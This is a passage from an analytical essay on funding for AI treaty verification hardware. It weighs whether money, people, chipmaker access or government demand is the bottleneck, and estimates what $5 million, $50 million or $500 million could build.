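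Most of the work is on devices that a small engineering firm can build and test on a rack. The three problems with no published work require either access to the inside of a leading chip, which a modest grant to an outside team cannot buy, or a close study of how a state might disguise its code.

### Is money the bottleneck?

People who work on verification disagree about what the gap shows. Some think the funding has been too small to support enough teams. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues optimistically estimate that barely 50 people work in the field worldwide, and say that no verification technology is mature. They also call access to hardware a major bottleneck. A leading AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. At those prices,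 Amodo's 2024 grant, the largest in the round, would have bought less than half a rack. All the dedicated hardware grants together would have bought one rack and left $2.5 million for people.

Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. It reports on a two-day workshop in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first product to build. The product combines add-on devices in the data centre with a small, isolated checking cluster.

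The headcount also suggests that the published grants understate what donors and employers spend. Fifty people at $100,000 to $200,000 each, including overheads, cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The dedicated hardware grants average $1.8 million a year, enough for 9 to 18 of them. General support, company budgets and private donors such as Longview's clients must pay for most of the rest. The gap between funding and cost is probably smaller than the ratios above imply, but unpublished funding would have to be several times the published funding to close it.

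Ammann and Dalrymple think that how the money is distributed matters as much as the amount. They argue that disconnected academic grants tend to produce slow, scattered work with little relevance to leading chips. They would prefer either a DARPA-style programme with competing teams or a "focused research organisation", a nonprofit that hires one team to reach fixed technical goals. The 2024 round split $4.1 million among nine grants, which is close to the pattern they criticise.

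The opposing view is that the work may be held back by a shortage of skilled people rather than money. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers some evidence for this. It advertised for people to form or join the founding team of an organisation to build FlexHEGs, and Longview had a sum in mind before it had a recipient. Cankaya wants network engineers, chip security specialists and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading, all of whom can earn more elsewhere. He also reports that there is hardly any research community working on AI treaty verification in mainland China, where a mechanism would need expert critics before Beijing could trust it.

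Chipmakers may be the obstacle instead, because the deepest checks need access to Nvidia's proprietary links or to memory protected by its confidential computing. Longview prefers mechanisms that work with existing chips, which avoids waiting for Nvidia but rules out those checks. Fist and colleagues think US government leadership may be necessary to get leading AI companies to work closely together on verification.

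A third possibility is that no government has ordered anything. Amodo says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims about AI matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. The natural American customer would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing AI. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks it already has. With that shortfall, the centre is poorly placed to buy anything new.

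Demand is growing among people who build AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI workers, including senior executives at competing companies, asked Washington to help build the tools for pacing AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help to build*). Their request doesn't commit anyone to buying those tools. Participants at Cankaya's workshop disagreed about whether a finished, well-tested system would change leaders' decisions. Some thought it would remove the main excuse for racing, which is that the other side cannot be checked. Others thought governments were racing because they expected to gain from it, and that being able to check a rival would not change this.

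The grant rounds give mixed evidence on whether good proposals are scarce. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 FlexHEG round, which funded hardware, ended about 2% above its $4 million ceiling. A round short of good proposals would more likely have ended below its ceiling. But the fund's 2025 main round, which covered all subjects, reached $34.33 million, 72% above its $20 million ceiling, and its 2026 round more than doubled its top estimate. This suggests that the hardware proposals were good enough to fund but not good enough to persuade the same donors to go far over the ceiling.

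The evidence from renewals is also ambiguous. TamperSec's second hardware grant was 30% larger than its first, so at least one team could use more money, but the fund doesn't publish how many teams applied to any hardware round or how much they asked for.

The fund already has estimates from its recommenders that could largely settle whether money was scarce, because they show whether another $1 million in 2024 would have gone to strong or weak proposals. Each recommender may publish their own estimates if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it. If Gray and Mallah did so, outsiders would know far more about this.

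The main obstacle to AI verification probably changes with the stage of the work. Before a prototype exists, the shortages of money and people are largely the same problem. Few chip engineers will leave a secure job for a one-year grant of a few hundred thousand dollars, but many might for five years of funding. Once a prototype exists, more research money does little unless a chipmaker agrees to install the device and a government asks for it.

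### What $5 million, $50 million or $500 million could finish

A funder with $5 million could finish a tested location verification system if its cost fell near the low end of the $3.5 million to $12 million range. It could also pay for a one-year trial of inspections at a cooperative company's data centre, for $0.3 million to $0.7 million. A government could use the results of both, and neither requires solving a hard research problem, although the location system depends on the security of the chips' signing keys.

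Funders could instead offer prizes. Fist and colleagues suggest small contests for problems with a clear test of success, such as using power readings to tell what kind of job a data centre is running, or speeding up cryptographic proofs of AI work. The funder pays only if someone succeeds, and does not have to supply hardware. Prizes suit problems where nobody knows which team is best, but they exclude teams that cannot afford their own server rack.

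Five million dollars is not enough to finish a FlexHEG, which Ammann and Dalrymple estimate would cost six times as much. Spreading the money over several components would repeat the approach of the 2024 funding round.

With **$50 million**, a funder could pay for one ambitious system. It could be a complete FlexHEG prototype, at about $30 million, with up to $20 million left for attacks on it. Or it could be network taps and the software to re-run and interpret declared work, which would cost $24.5 million to $77 million including testing, or about $51 million at the midpoint. Taps are the safer choice for a funder who wants results within three years, because a pilot already exists and the devices work with today's chips. FlexHEGs would be more valuable if they worked, because they can also stop a violation.

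At this scale the shortage of people starts to matter. Spending the whole sum on salaries of $250,000 to $350,000 would employ 48 to 67 people for three years, roughly doubling the field.

Part of the testing money could go into a contest that Fist and colleagues call an adversarial grand challenge. Several teams would each receive a small cluster, run real AI work on it, and then sign mock agreements with each other about how to use their chips. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. One rack for each of four teams would cost more than $12 million in total, unless AI companies lent the machines. The contest would test a whole system against people trying to beat it, which the published grants have not paid anyone to do.

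A funder with $500 million could deploy several approaches at once. For 100,000 chips over five years, FlexHEGs, a trusted cluster with its software, location verification and inspections would together cost about $108 million to $524 million, so almost any combination of the estimates fits the budget. The funder could also pay competing teams to build the same part, which would reduce the risk that one hidden flaw affects every device.

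The sum would cover little beyond that fleet. FlexHEGs alone would cost $265 million to $2.2 billion for a million chips, and replacing 100,000 insecure chips early would cost $3 billion. No philanthropic budget could cover zero-knowledge proofs of full training runs until their overhead falls by a factor of hundreds. The funder also could not buy access to a foreign data centre. Without an agreement, only companies that volunteered would host the devices, and no rival state would have to accept the readings.

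Running costs would continue after the fifth year. For 100,000 chips, maintaining the FlexHEG devices would cost $1.25 million to $12.5 million a year, and inspectors' salaries would add to that. Member states fund the IAEA's safeguards through yearly contributions, and the parties to an AI agreement would have to take over funding in the same way from whoever paid for the first devices.
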